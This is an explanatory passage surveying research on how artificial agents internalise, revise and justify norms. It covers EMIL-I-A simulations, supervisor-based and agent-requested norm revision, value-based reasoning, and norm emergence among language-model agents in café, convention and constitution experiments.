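The agent adds up the cues, scales the total and adds it to the norm's previous salience, keeping salience between 0 and 1. Suppose a driver obeys a norm, sees six neighbours obey it and sees three violate it unpunished. The total before scaling is 0.99 + 6 × 0.33 − 3 × 0.66 = 0.99, with each unpunished violation cancelling out the compliance of two neighbours. If someone penalises one of the three violators and cites the norm, the total rises to 2.64. This raises the total five times as much as one more neighbour obeying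 would.

A version of EMIL-I-A published in 2015 states the conditions exactly. Let Sal(*n*) be the salience of norm *n*, and Eval(*n*) the number of times in a row that the agent's calculation has produced the same decision. The agent internalises the norm if:

Sal(*n*) = 1 and Eval(*n*) ≥ 10

A single different decision sets the count back to zero. After internalising the norm, the agent stops calculating but continues to track salience. It gives the norm up and can start calculating again if there is a rival norm *m* for the same situation and:

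Sal(*n*) = 0 and Sal(*m*) > Sal(*n*)

The gap between these conditions keeps an agent from switching back and forth between two norms of similar salience. It also means that an agent keeps following a norm whose salience has fallen to 0.1, although it would not internalise that norm now. Taken literally, the second condition means that an agent would never drop a norm that had no rival, even if everyone else had abandoned it.

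In an emergency, an agent can set a norm aside once without abandoning it. If an ambulance approaches with its siren on, a driver at a green light compares the salience of the emergency with that of the norm for green lights, and waits if the emergency is more salient. The designers fixed the salience of each emergency in advance, which they admit is a shortcut.

### What happens when punishment ends

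Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte tested their agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each population had 100 agents. Ten were educators, which had a norm of cooperation and sent messages about it. The rest were internalisers or strategic agents. Strategic agents had no representation of norms and repeated whichever action had given them the highest payoff in the past. A punisher gave up 1 unit to take 4 from a defector.

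In one version, punishment was certain until step 600 and impossible afterwards. The internalisers took around 600 steps to internalise the norm, so most had barely done so when punishment ended. Averaged over 25 runs, cooperation lasted longer in populations with more internalisers. These populations also needed fewer punishments to sustain it. In comparable runs, agents that recognised the norm but could not internalise it defected once they thought the chance of punishment was below 30 per cent. This comparison separates the effect of internalising a norm from that of merely knowing about it.

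Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte reject the idea of a society made up entirely of internalisers, because internalisers need some other kinds of agent around them to drop a norm when necessary. An internaliser keeps complying, and the others take its compliance as a sign that the norm is still active. If every agent did this, a norm could persist after it had stopped serving its purpose, without anyone noticing.

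### Switching norms in a market

The 2015 version is tested on a harder problem, in which the norm that works best changes over time. Fifty agents offer one another computing services, and a service loses quality if it has too many users. Sharing a service keeps its provider busy for a while, so a purely selfish agent asks for services but never offers any. The two competing norms are "always share" and "share only while you can still guarantee high quality". Each run lasts 20,000 steps, and the results are averages over 25 runs.

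In the most demanding test, the designers changed the conditions three times. All the agents were EMIL-I-A agents that knew both norms from the start.

| From step | Change | Norm that agents internalise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Services can take unlimited users, and users want high quality | Always share |
| 2,000 | Each service can take only three users before its quality drops | Share only at high quality |
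| 5,000 | Users now accept low quality | Always share |
| 15,000 | Users want high quality again | Share only at high quality |

The agents adapted because dissatisfied users punished providers, which changed the salience of the two norms. Adapting took time, and some transactions failed after each change while the agents worked out which norm now applied.

The designers then replaced some of these agents with self-interested ones that learned from their payoffs. The share of successful transactions rose in proportion to the number of EMIL-I-A agents. This shows less about internalisation than the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment did, because any of several other differences between the agents could account for it. The self-interested agents had no concept of a norm and never punished anyone, while the EMIL-I-A agents recognised norms and punished regardless of the effect on their own payoffs.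 The designers had also expected internalisation to reduce computing time, but accepted that their experiments did not establish this.

A further experiment varied how many agents knew the norms at the start. When none did, no agent ever recognised a norm. Five of the 50 agents were enough for both norms to spread, and after about step 5,000 the initial number made no difference. The agents could therefore choose between norms and pass them on, but could not produce one themselves.

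Where an agent stands in the network also affects which norm it adopts. The designers placed 60 agents in a ring, each with six neighbours, and gave different parts of the ring different conditions. Both norms survived, each in the parts that suited it. *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems* (2024) also describes the shape of social networks as crucial. It describes emotions and shared values as important too, though EMIL-I-A does not model emotions.

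The agents could also break a norm in an emergency, but onlookers treated each exception as an unpunished violation, which made the norm less salient. If emergencies happened too often, the agents went back to calculating whether to comply. Like the n-BDI firefighter, they could not add the exception to the norm.

### An agent's own norm

An agent that has internalised a norm follows it without needing a threat or a reward, and in that respect the norm is its own. For example, a robot that has internalised the norm of letting heavy loads go first does so even when it is alone with one other robot at night. But the robot no longer considers whether the norm is a good one, and that judgement is central to norm autonomy. The modeller Joshua Epstein described internalisation as learning not to think about norms, and gave the example that he never considers being a nudist for the day when he gets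 dressed in the morning.

EMIL-I-A's designers reply that internalisation has degrees. At the shallowest level, the agent still believes the norm exists and pursues compliance for its own sake, with guilt or pride replacing outside enforcement. At a deeper level, the norm becomes an ordinary personal goal. For example, someone may give up meat for ethical reasons and later avoid it because they now dislike the taste. The agent acts automatically only at the deepest level, as a driver does when braking at a red light.

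They add that every level is reversible. For example, a driver who has stopped automatically can drive on when a police officer waves the traffic through. Agents would then act quickly and reliably from habit most of the time, but could still deliberate when something unusual happened.

The program supports only part of this reply. Its designers say that it models the shallowest level, but its agents comply without making a decision, which is closer to the deepest. The agents can stop following a norm, but only when other agents' behaviour changes or in an emergency that the designers have defined. If every robot on a shift leaves oil on the floor until ten, the norm stays salient and nothing prompts a robot to question it. In Verhagen's definition, a conflict among an agent's own goals can prompt it to change a norm, but an EMIL-I-A agent that wants to prevent falls would keep leaving the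 oil.

Agents that do not reconsider every norm still have an advantage, because internalised norms resist self-serving changes such as the paper carrier's "paper goes first". An agent could keep that advantage and still exercise judgement if it examined a norm carefully before internalising it and reviewed it occasionally afterwards.

Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte did propose such an examination, listing consistency with an agent's beliefs, goals and existing norms among the factors that affect which norms it internalises. The later version implements only salience and the saving of calculation. A consistency check would let a robot that already held a norm about preventing falls refuse to internalise the shift's norm about oil, however many other robots followed it.

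## Revising norms in running systems, 2017–2026

An EMIL-I-A agent that has internalised a norm keeps following it as long as the other agents do, so a bad norm that everyone obeys can last indefinitely. Replacing such a norm while the system is running requires evidence that it is failing and a standard for choosing a better one. Researchers have looked for evidence in records of agents' behaviour and in agents' complaints. They have used either the objectives of whoever runs the system or the values that norms are meant to serve as the standard.

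### A supervisor that compares obedience with results

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2017) proposes a supervisor, a program outside the agents that can replace their norms. It monitors the agents, sanctions violations, and records the circumstances, such as the time of day, in which agents obey or break each norm. It then compares these records with how well the system is achieving its objectives to decide whether to revise the norms.

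One of their examples is a speed limit on a road 10 kilometres long. In a simplified notation, the norm is:

(*on the road*, F(*speed above 15 km/h*), *no deadline*, *€10,000 fine*)

F marks a prohibition, and the other parts are the condition under which it applies, its deadline and its sanction. The designer's objective is that no car spends more than 35 minutes on the road. At 15 km/h the journey takes 40 minutes, so every driver who obeys the norm defeats the objective. The supervisor could respond with a relaxation, a new norm that fewer of the possible journeys violate. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest three, and simple arithmetic shows what each would achieve:

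| Relaxed norm | Fastest legal journey |
|---|---|
| The limit applies only in heavy traffic | 40 minutes in heavy traffic, unrestricted otherwise |
| The limit rises to 20 km/h | 30 minutes |
| The limit applies only to the first half of the road | 20 minutes, plus the time for the second half |

The first relaxation still defeats the objective whenever traffic is heavy. The last relaxation works if drivers average at least 20 km/h over the second half.

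The supervisor could also keep the limit and cut the fine to €5. More drivers would then break the limit and finish in time. This is an odd repair, because the system would meet its objective only because drivers broke its rules, and a conscientious driver would still take 40 minutes.

When a norm is too weak, the supervisor can strengthen it. On another road, drivers must stay below 50 km/h or pay €5, and the objective is to keep noise in the neighbourhood down. If drivers often break the speed limit and the neighbourhood is too noisy, the supervisor can extend the limit to the surrounding area, admit only scooters, or raise the fine to €10,000.

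Some revisions change what a norm forbids without making it stricter or looser overall. Dell'Anna and colleagues call such a change an alteration and warn that its effects are hard to predict. Suppose cars from one end of a narrow stretch of road always go first. This works until traffic from that end becomes heavy and the queue at the other end grows too long. Reversing the priority would be an alteration because it would forbid different journeys.

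They reported no experiments in that paper. In *Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks* (2018), they gave the supervisor a Bayesian network, which is a model of how the probability of one event depends on others. It can estimate how likely the system is to achieve an objective when agents obey a norm and when they break it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 drivers on the 10-kilometre road obey the limit and none finishes in time, while 36 of the 40 who break it do:

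- P(in time, given that the driver obeys) = 0 / 60 = 0
- P(in time, given that the driver speeds) = 36 / 40 = 0.9

These figures suggest that the norm is at fault. If they were reversed, the norm would be sound and the supervisor should get more drivers to obey it.

The comparison can mislead if drivers speed mainly when the road is empty. Raising the limit would then do little for drivers in heavy traffic, who could not go faster anyway. The supervisor therefore has to use the circumstances it records to compare drivers who travelled in similar conditions.

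Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, revised only the sanctions. The supervisor combined the network with some knowledge of the agents' preferences to help estimate how they would react to a different fine. In a traffic simulator, two strategies that used this knowledge converged faster than strategies that did not. The reported advantage was in speed, so the final sanctions were not necessarily better.

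A supervisor of this kind judges norms only by the objectives its designer gave it. If the 35-minute target itself led to accidents, the supervisor would keep relaxing the limit until drivers met the target, unless the designer had also made safety an objective.

Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, prefer systems in which agents regulate one another, so the power to revise norms need not belong to a supervisor. They draw on a model with separate roles for checking whether past sanctions worked and for updating the norms and sanctions in response. In their own programming language, sanctions have separate conditions from norms, so an agent that misses a deadline can escape a fine if it was dealing with an emergency. A designer could then correct an unfair sanction without changing the norm.

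### Learning a norm from records

A supervisor has far more options when it rewrites a norm than when it adjusts a fine, which is a single number. In *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) studied how hard it is to find a norm from traces, which are recorded sequences of states. Each trace is labelled good or bad according to whether the behaviour met the system's objective, and the task is to find a norm that all of the bad traces and none of the good ones violate.

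Such a method would be useful where the objective cannot itself be a norm. In a traffic system, the objective is to prevent collisions, but forbidding them would achieve little because drivers do not directly control whether they happen. If the collisions in the records always occur at very high speeds, drivers can obey a norm against those speeds.

Suppose a depot has recorded two traces of a robot:

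- Good: enters the junction, goes slowly, leaves the junction, goes fast
- Bad: enters the junction, goes fast, leaves the junction

Both traces would violate a general ban on going fast, but only the bad trace violates a prohibition that starts when the robot enters the junction and ends when it leaves.

To find this prohibition, a program has to choose a condition, a forbidden state and a deadline, each of which can be any set of the states in the records. With 10 different states, each part has 2¹⁰ options, which makes about a billion possible prohibitions. With 20 states, there are over a billion billion. A computer can check any one of them quickly, but Dell'Anna and colleagues proved that finding a correct one is NP-complete. Finding a correct obligation, or a correct set of norms up to a given size, is also NP-complete.

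In some cases no correct norm exists. Let *s*₁ be the state in which a robot stands in a doorway. Suppose the trace *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ is good, and *s*₁, *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ is bad because the robot stood there for two steps and caused a jam. No norm of this form, or combination of such norms, can separate the traces, because these norms can refer to being in the doorway but not to how long the robot has been there. The depot would first have to record how long robots stand in doorways, so revising norms sometimes requires a more detailed description of what agents do.

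Dell'Anna and colleagues also considered a system whose users have already accepted a norm that does not work. The aim is to correct the norm with as few changes as possible, measured, for example, by the number of alternatives added to or removed from its condition, forbidden state and deadline. Deciding whether a correction exists within a given number of changes is also NP-complete, so starting from an existing norm does not make the problem easy in general.

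These results matter more in a running system than they did for social laws, which a designer had to compute only once. An agent that revises its norms while it works may have to solve the problem again whenever conditions change, and no known method guarantees a correct minimal revision in time. The agent could accept a larger change than necessary, consider only a few candidates, or keep the old norm while a slower process searches for a new one. But the results concern the worst case, and the problem may be easy for a depot whose records contain only a few states.

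A fast method could still produce a bad norm, because the traces show only how agents behaved before the change. If the depot bans high speeds in the junction, robots may start cutting through the loading bay. The new norm would then cause collisions there, even though it fit every recorded trace.

### Agents that ask for a new norm

An agent that works under a norm may notice a problem well before an outside observer does. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020), in *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, therefore proposed that agents should be able to request changes to the norms. They expected an agent to do so in four situations:

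- Obeying the current norms leads to a state that the system is supposed to avoid.
- The agent repeatedly concludes that breaking a norm is the rational choice.
- The agent thinks of a norm that would produce better results for itself or the system.
- The agent is dissatisfied with a norm, for instance because it forbids a more efficient way of working.

The n-BDI firefighter would qualify on the second ground. It could ask for an exception to the brigade's norm instead of breaking the norm whenever a victim was within reach.

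An agent that wants an exception sends a request to a synthesiser, a specialised agent that oversees a group of agents and sees what they do. The synthesiser drafts a norm, defends it in discussion with the other synthesisers, and amends it if they find a problem. Morris-Martin and colleagues gave synthesisers this task because they thought that most agents would know too little about the whole system to write good norms, and that requiring this skill would exclude simpler agents.

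If enough synthesisers agree, the draft goes to a final decision-maker called the Oracle, which can see the state of the whole system. Where a bad norm could be catastrophic, a person might have to approve the change. Morris-Martin and colleagues note that the person and the system could then disagree about what the system is for, and might need an arbitrator.

The framework lets dissatisfied agents request a change to a norm instead of leaving. In López y López and colleagues' model, a firefighter's resignation changed nothing for the others. Here, a successful request changes the norm for the whole brigade.

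In *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis*, Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues (2023) built a working system that revises norms in response to agents' reports. An agent reports what it tried to do, what happened, and what it expected to happen and why. It also supplies a trace of up to seven states: the one in which it acted, up to three before it and up to three after. The synthesiser turns this into examples of what should and should not happen. XHAIL, a program that learns logical rules from examples, then searches for a revision that fits them without creating new conflicts. If it finds none, the norms stay as they are.

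Many earlier methods only added or removed obligations, prohibitions or permissions. XHAIL can also revise constitutive norms, the rules about what counts as what. For example, a depot could settle a complaint about heavy loads by changing the definition of "heavy".

In a case study, the framework produced norms that resolved conflicts while the system was running. Morris-Martin and colleagues present this as a proof of concept with simple agents, which always obeyed the norms and blamed the norms for any unwanted state they detected. So even a robot that caused a jam through its own bad planning would request a new norm.

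The vote provides limited protection against bad revisions. Each synthesiser accepts a draft if its own agents could perform the action under the new norms. Suppose a robot asks for permission to leave crates in a corridor. If every robot could do the same, every synthesiser would vote in favour, even though the crates might block the corridor. The Oracle would then have to reject the draft, but in this version it consults a record of unacceptable revisions, so it can do this only if somebody foresaw the problem.

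The supervisor and the synthesisers are likely to miss different faults. A supervisor may sacrifice an agent's goals for the system's objectives, and the agent has no way to object. With the synthesisers, agents can request changes, but they have little reason to report a norm that suits them all and harms somebody else. These agents also lack full norm autonomy. They can notice that a norm is bad and sometimes suggest a replacement, but the synthesisers draft the norm and the Oracle decides.

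### Values that justify breaking a norm

A supervisor needs objectives and the Oracle needs a record of unacceptable revisions, but neither approach includes a justification for those standards. Bench-Capon and Modgil look for one in values, which are purposes such as safety, equality or wealth. Each agent ranks its values and prefers actions that promote the ones it ranks highest.

They illustrate the advantage with a park where bollards keep vehicles out to protect visitors. If a visitor has a heart attack, the bollards also keep out the ambulance. An agent that knew only the rule against vehicles would have no reason to let the ambulance in, but one that knew the rule was there for safety would.

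Values can also guide how an agent breaks a norm. British drivers must keep to the left, a rule that Bench-Capon and Modgil connect with two values, safety and progress. Suppose a parked car blocks the lane:

| What the driver does | Another car is approaching | The other lane is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on or slows down | Hits the parked car | Hits the parked car |
| Stops | Is safe but makes no progress | Is safe but makes no progress |
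| Changes lane | Risks a head-on collision | Is safe and makes progress |
| Mounts the pavement | Endangers any pedestrians | Endangers any pedestrians |

The first two choices obey the rule, but each defeats at least one of its purposes. If another car is approaching, a driver who ranks safety above progress stops. If the other lane is clear, the same driver changes lane, which breaks the rule without harming anyone. Driving onto the pavement would also break the rule, but would put pedestrians at risk.

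The agent reasons with arguments that attack each other. For example, "Stay in lane, to avoid a collision" attacks "Change lane, to make progress". An attack succeeds unless the agent ranks the value promoted by the attacked argument above the value promoted by the attacking one. A reckless driver who ranks progress above safety could therefore reject the attack and change lane. Value-based reasoning makes the driver's priorities explicit, but it leads to good decisions only if the ranking is good.

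A justified violation can also lead to a better norm. Bench-Capon and Modgil draw on the philosopher R. M. Hare's idea that people sometimes work out a moral problem from first principles, then condense the answer into a simple principle for later use. An agent could similarly record what made its violation right and add it to the norm as an exception. For example, "keep left" could become "keep left unless something blocks the lane and nobody is coming". US courts similarly developed an exception for cars to the constitutional limits on searches. The n-BDI firefighter and the EMIL-I-A agents had no step for adding exceptions to a norm, so their exceptions remained violations.

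The agent still needs a ranking of values that others will accept. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest finding the ranking that best explains how judges have decided conflicting claims, though several rankings may fit the same decisions. They also suggest deriving one from fables, which people wrote to recommend particular priorities. They see some merit in letting agents have different rankings, because giving every agent the same one would impose the designer's morality on all of them.

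They decided against learning norms from large sets of cases, because such methods give weight to common patterns, while justified violations are rare. A court can establish an exception with a single decision. Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, address part of this difficulty with a system that learns norms by exploring and by imitating experts. It expresses the norms as short, human-readable constraints that are defeasible, meaning that other considerations can override them. Deane and Ray also found that forming the rules interactively helped the system reach accurate norms sooner.

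Because the system's norms are explicit, people or other agents can inspect and dispute them, which would be hard to do with a habit learned from rewards. But an agent that imitates experts learns only which norms they follow. If the experts always leave oil on the floor until ten, the agent could learn an explicit norm to do the same.

### Choosing norms by their values

A group of agents can also use values to compare norms before adopting them. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, a position paper, proposes that a human team translate each value into a permanent goal that an agent can satisfy to varying degrees. A depot might measure care by the share of urgent loads that arrive on time, and fairness by how evenly the robots share waiting time. An agent never finishes pursuing such a goal, because a depot that is fair now can later become unfair.

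When somebody proposes a norm, each agent uses game theory to predict how the others would act under it and what the outcome would be. It then scores the outcome on each value and compares the scores with its own priorities. The following example uses invented scores for the vehicle that robots A and B share. Robot A weights care at 0.6 and fairness at 0.4, while B's weights are reversed.

| Norm | Care | Fairness | A's total | B's total |
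|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Most urgent load first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| First come, first served, except that medicine goes first | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Each robot's total is the average of the scores, weighted by its priorities. If the robots considered only the first two norms, they would disagree. The exception for medicine gives both a better result, and they can find this exception without agreeing on which value matters more.

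The position paper instead describes the comparison as a measure of similarity between an agent's priorities and a norm's scores, and leaves the exact measure open. A literal measure of similarity would give strange results. Robot A, whose priorities are 0.6 for care and 0.4 for fairness, would prefer a norm that scored 0.6 and 0.4 to one that scored 0.8 for both.

Agents that predict the outcome of a new norm avoid one weakness of learning from traces, because they consider how others would respond to it. But their predictions may be wrong where people are involved. Bench-Capon and Modgil cite reviews of well over a hundred experiments with simple bargaining and sharing games, none of which matched the predictions of standard game theory.

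The negotiation resembles Boella and van der Torre's social delegation cycle, with values in place of desires. This gives the agents a common basis for argument, but the position paper accepts that the result may favour agents with more power. The paper does not cover the rules for how agents vote or who may take part.

### Value-aware agents

*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) divides agents into three types by how they deal with norms. A norm-unaware agent does not reason about norms, so an outside system may have to force it to comply. A norm-aware agent decides whether to comply by considering its goals, the penalty and the chance of enforcement. A value-aware agent can also help create and revise norms by reasoning about the values they support.

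Kampik and colleagues also describe a vaccination programme in which John, who cares for a vulnerable relative, wants an early appointment. His case can illustrate the three types of agent. A norm-unaware booking agent would request the appointment and leave the clinic's system to reject it. A norm-aware agent might find that John was not eligible and consider whether to exaggerate his case. A value-aware agent could propose that carers receive priority, because the rules exist to protect vulnerable people.

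An agent might also have to vote on norm changes that other agents propose. Kampik and colleagues distinguish selfish agents, which support a change if it benefits them, from altruistic ones, which support it if it benefits everyone. An agent that can reason about values may therefore still use that ability to benefit itself.

Value-aware agents come close to norm autonomy because they take part in generating, judging and revising norms. But a norm-autonomous agent also uses its norms to judge its own goals, which the definition of a value-aware agent does not require. John's booking agent could improve the vaccination rules without asking whether it was legitimate for John to go ahead of others. A value-aware agent may also have only one vote on a shared norm, whereas Verhagen's agent can change its own norms.

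### Whether values end the regress

An agent that judges norms by other norms eventually has to ask what justifies the norms it relies on. If it appeals to values, it can judge "most urgent load first" to be the better norm because it promotes care, but it can then ask why care should outrank fairness. A ranking of values needs justification just as much as the higher-order norms that a designer might fix, because both are used to judge other norms.

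*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* lets only the design team question how values are defined. Its agents cannot reason about a value such as care in general, only about the goal that represents it. If the designers define care as delivering urgent loads on time, a robot that rushes medicine past an injured worker scores well and cannot recognise that the definition is wrong. The position paper defends this arrangement because it keeps people in control, and concludes that the agents lack moral agency.

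Bench-Capon and Modgil's agents take their ranking of values from society, as expressed in court verdicts. This should make the agents' decisions acceptable to the people around them. But judges reach verdicts partly by applying existing norms, so those norms help to justify the values that the agents use to judge norms. The courts of an unjust society would also supply an unjust ranking.

Moving the question from norms to values still has practical benefits. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz found that people in all major cultures recognise much the same broad types of value, though they rank them differently. Agents that disagree about a norm may therefore share a value they can argue from. Agents can also use a value to detect that a norm is failing even when everyone obeys it.

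Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* that methods of norm revision often consider only compliance or effectiveness, and should also measure how well norms fit people's values. For example, if a vaccination requirement stayed in force after the pandemic had ended, a system that measured only compliance would not detect the problem. Possible signs of a poor fit include repeated violations, open challenges to a norm and falling trust in institutions. Agents might also test a norm by deliberately breaking it where the risk is low and explaining which value they were serving.

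This is a research agenda without a tested method, and it does not treat values as fixed. When norms and values conflict, an organisation can revise its norms, or its members can reconsider their values. Norms can also change values, as when people internalise a rule and come to care about its purpose. The process resembles Neurath's ship, which sailors must rebuild at sea, because norms and values are revised while still in use.

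If norms and values can both change, however, a better fit between them is not always an improvement. If robots on the morning shift leave oil on the floor, they could resolve the conflict with their concern for safety by clearing up spills sooner or by caring less about falls. Either change would bring the shift closer to what Ajmeri and colleagues call equilibrium. The robots cannot choose between the two by measuring fit, so they would need another reason to keep caring about falls.

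## Language-model agents and norms, 2023–2026

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. To make an agent from one, researchers give the model a prompt describing the agent's situation and turn its reply into an action. The agent's norms can then be ordinary sentences in the prompt, such as "Let the heaviest load take the lift first." The agent can apply such a sentence to cases nobody listed, write an objection to it, or write a replacement. If the robots on the morning shift had norms in this form, they could argue about whether to keep caring about falls.

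Earlier programs could revise norms using only the vocabulary their designers had supplied. In the work of Dell'Anna and colleagues, for example, norms could not include how long a robot had stood in a doorway until somebody added that duration to the records. A language model can write "Do not stand in a doorway for more than a few seconds" without this preparation, although the robot still needs a way to measure the time.

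Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, proposed that agents use language models to discover norms, reason about them and comply with them. They imagine a robot looking after a child under three who asks for a large pair of scissors. The robot has general norms but none about scissors, so it queries a language model about whether fetching them would break a norm. The model identifies two norms that would be broken. When the robot requests an alternative, the model suggests getting the mother's consent for safety scissors. The robot then stores the new, more specific norms so it doesn't have to query the model again.

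Savarimuthu and colleagues ran no experiment, and they warned that language models can invent facts. The robot in their example derives narrower norms from its general ones without questioning the general ones. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) lists identifying norms, detecting violations and deciding whether to comply as abilities expected of a norm-capable agent, but it does not list changing a norm.

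Designers give up some certainty in exchange for this flexibility. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) points out that with formal rules, a designer could prove that obedient agents would never cause gridlock, as Shoham and Tennenholtz did for their traffic laws. Nobody can prove this for a rule containing "a few seconds", because each agent may interpret the phrase differently.

### Norms in a simulated café

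*Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) presents an early system of this kind, CRSEC. The name comes from its modules for creation and representation, spreading, evaluation, and compliance. Ten agents spend two simulated days in a café. Three are norm entrepreneurs, which campaign for their own norms. The other seven start without any norms, though their descriptions give them opinions about smoking, noise and tipping.

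The program prompts a language model with each entrepreneur's description to generate five norms. It stores each norm as a sentence with an importance score from 1 to 100 and a type label. Injunctive norms prescribe what people ought to do, such as not smoking indoors. Descriptive norms are what most people do, such as tipping after a meal, so they are closer to regularities than to norms in the sense used so far.

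Norms spread mainly through conflict. When an entrepreneur sees another agent break one of its norms, it starts a conversation. An ordinary agent that has acquired norms decides whether to speak up based on its personality. Afterwards, the program prompts the language model to identify what the two agents disagreed about, judge whether a norm would prevent the disagreement from recurring, and word that norm. Agents can also pick up norms by reflecting on what they see.

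The listening agent accepts the norm if it matches the conversation, has the right type, and neither repeats nor contradicts a norm the agent already holds. The program then includes the accepted norms in the prompts it uses to plan the agent's day and choose its actions.

An agent also condenses its norms once their importance scores add up to more than 350. The human evaluators noticed that most norms scored between 80 and 100, so four or five are enough to trigger this. The language model groups the norms by theme and writes a general norm to replace each group. In an example from the prompt, a ban on taking photos in public restrooms and a norm of being considerate in public become "Respect personal boundaries and comfort in public spaces." The program deactivates the originals, so the agent is left with vague advice in place of the clear ban on photos.

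Ren and colleagues ran the simulation five times with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By the end of the second day, all ten agents had accepted and complied with the norms against smoking indoors and making noise. Tipping also became established in every run, but took longer. In one case, a smoker called Carlos apologised when another customer complained, then lit another cigarette 12 minutes later. After an entrepreneur told him that the café did not allow smoking, he adopted the norm and reminded someone else of it the next day.

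The agents generated some norms themselves. For example, "Maintain a healthy environment" spread even though no entrepreneur had started with it. But the agents hardly judged norms, because the four checks mostly catch the language model's mistakes, and none tests whether a norm is good. The check for contradictions favours whichever norm an agent accepts first. A robot that had already accepted "Spills wait until ten" would reject "Clear up spills at once", even if many robots had fallen.

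The checks also don't include what the agent wants. Tom, a student with little money, tries to talk other customers out of tipping. This attitude is in his description, not his stored norms, so it could not make him reject a norm of tipping. The agents revise norms only by condensing them, because they have accumulated too many and not because their goals conflict.

### Conventions that nobody chose

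In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) neither gave their agents norms nor asked them to form any. In most of their experiments, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent could see the results of its last five meetings but was not told that it belonged to a larger population.

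Populations of agents built on four different models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, each settled on a single letter. Populations of up to 200 agents also did this. Populations settled on some letters more often than others, even where individual agents had shown no preference.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in Llama 3.1 with only two letters, Q and M. Agents with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After a match they almost always repeated their letter, and after a mismatch they almost always switched to their partner's. The asymmetry appeared at the third meeting:

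| First meeting | Second meeting | Third choice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chose M, partner chose Q | Agent chose Q, partner chose M | M, 85% of the time |
| Agent chose Q, partner chose M | Agent chose M, partner chose Q | Q, 45% of the time |

The two histories are the same except that the letters are swapped, so an agent that treated the letters alike would give the same percentage in both rows. Later meetings amplify the difference until the whole population chooses M. Testing each agent alone before the game would not have revealed this.

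The researchers also added agents that always used the less popular letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the population to convert everyone else. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

The agents created a convention about letters, but they have nothing to judge because every letter works equally well. No agent needs to believe that the others ought to choose M. When a committed minority overturns the convention, the other agents switch because their recent partners did, just as robots might gradually come to recharge at noon.

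### Groups that write a constitution

Later researchers gave agents an explicit procedure for making rules. In *Emergence World* (2026), for example, agents can amend a constitution if at least 70 per cent of them vote in favour. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) tested whether such a procedure helps. They used groups of six agents, all based on the model GPT-OSS-120B, and an overseer eliminated the worst performer at regular intervals.

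The constitutions used the format from *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), a set of rules in ordinary language, each with a priority. Some groups had no constitution. Others started with a blank one, and every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments to add, modify or repeal a rule. Amendments passed by simple majority. The remaining groups received a fixed constitution that a separate program had found by testing many candidates.

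The groups played three games, with ten runs for each game and type of group. Niranjani and colleagues scored each run on the group's productivity, survival and conflict, with a practical maximum of about 0.6. In a game where agents gathered resources on a grid, groups with the fixed constitution scored 0.458 and groups with their own rules scored about 0.319. In a trading game, the type of constitution made no significant difference.

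The remaining game shows most clearly how the methods differ. Each of six agents receives ten tokens per round and decides how many to put in a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool and divides it equally among them. If the multiplier is 1.5 and all six contribute everything, each gets 15 tokens back. An agent that contributes nothing while the others contribute everything gets 22.5, so each has an incentive to hold back. At a multiplier of 0.75, full contribution returns only 7.5 tokens each, and everyone would do better by keeping their ten.

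The program found its constitution at a multiplier of 1.5. It told agents to contribute all ten tokens every round and to spend one token punishing anyone who gave less. Niranjani and colleagues then used the same constitution with other multipliers:

| Multiplier | No constitution | Agents' own rules | Fixed constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
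| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The fixed constitution went from best to worst. Niranjani and colleagues concluded that rules the agents write themselves adapt to changed incentives because the agents can see the current multiplier.

The rising scores are weaker evidence for this than they look. The productivity score compares the agents' wealth with what they would earn by contributing everything, and that amount falls from 15 tokens a round to 7.5. Agents that kept their ten tokens would have two thirds of the first amount and more than the second, which helps explain why groups with no constitution also improved. Comparisons between groups that faced the same multiplier are better evidence. In each of these, groups using the agents' own rules scored higher than groups with no constitution, though the lead shrank from 0.048 to 0.023.

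Niranjani and colleagues also report that no group proposed punishment in the 30 runs where agents wrote their own rules. They attribute this to a reluctance to legislate sanctions against one's own members. But their examples of the agents' rules include a sanction, a 5 per cent penalty for contributing too little. The agents never proposed spending tokens to punish one another. They had a practical reason not to, since this would have made the punisher poorer and the overseer eliminated the poorest player. Castelfranchi and colleagues' norm-followers faced a similar problem when cheaters took their food.

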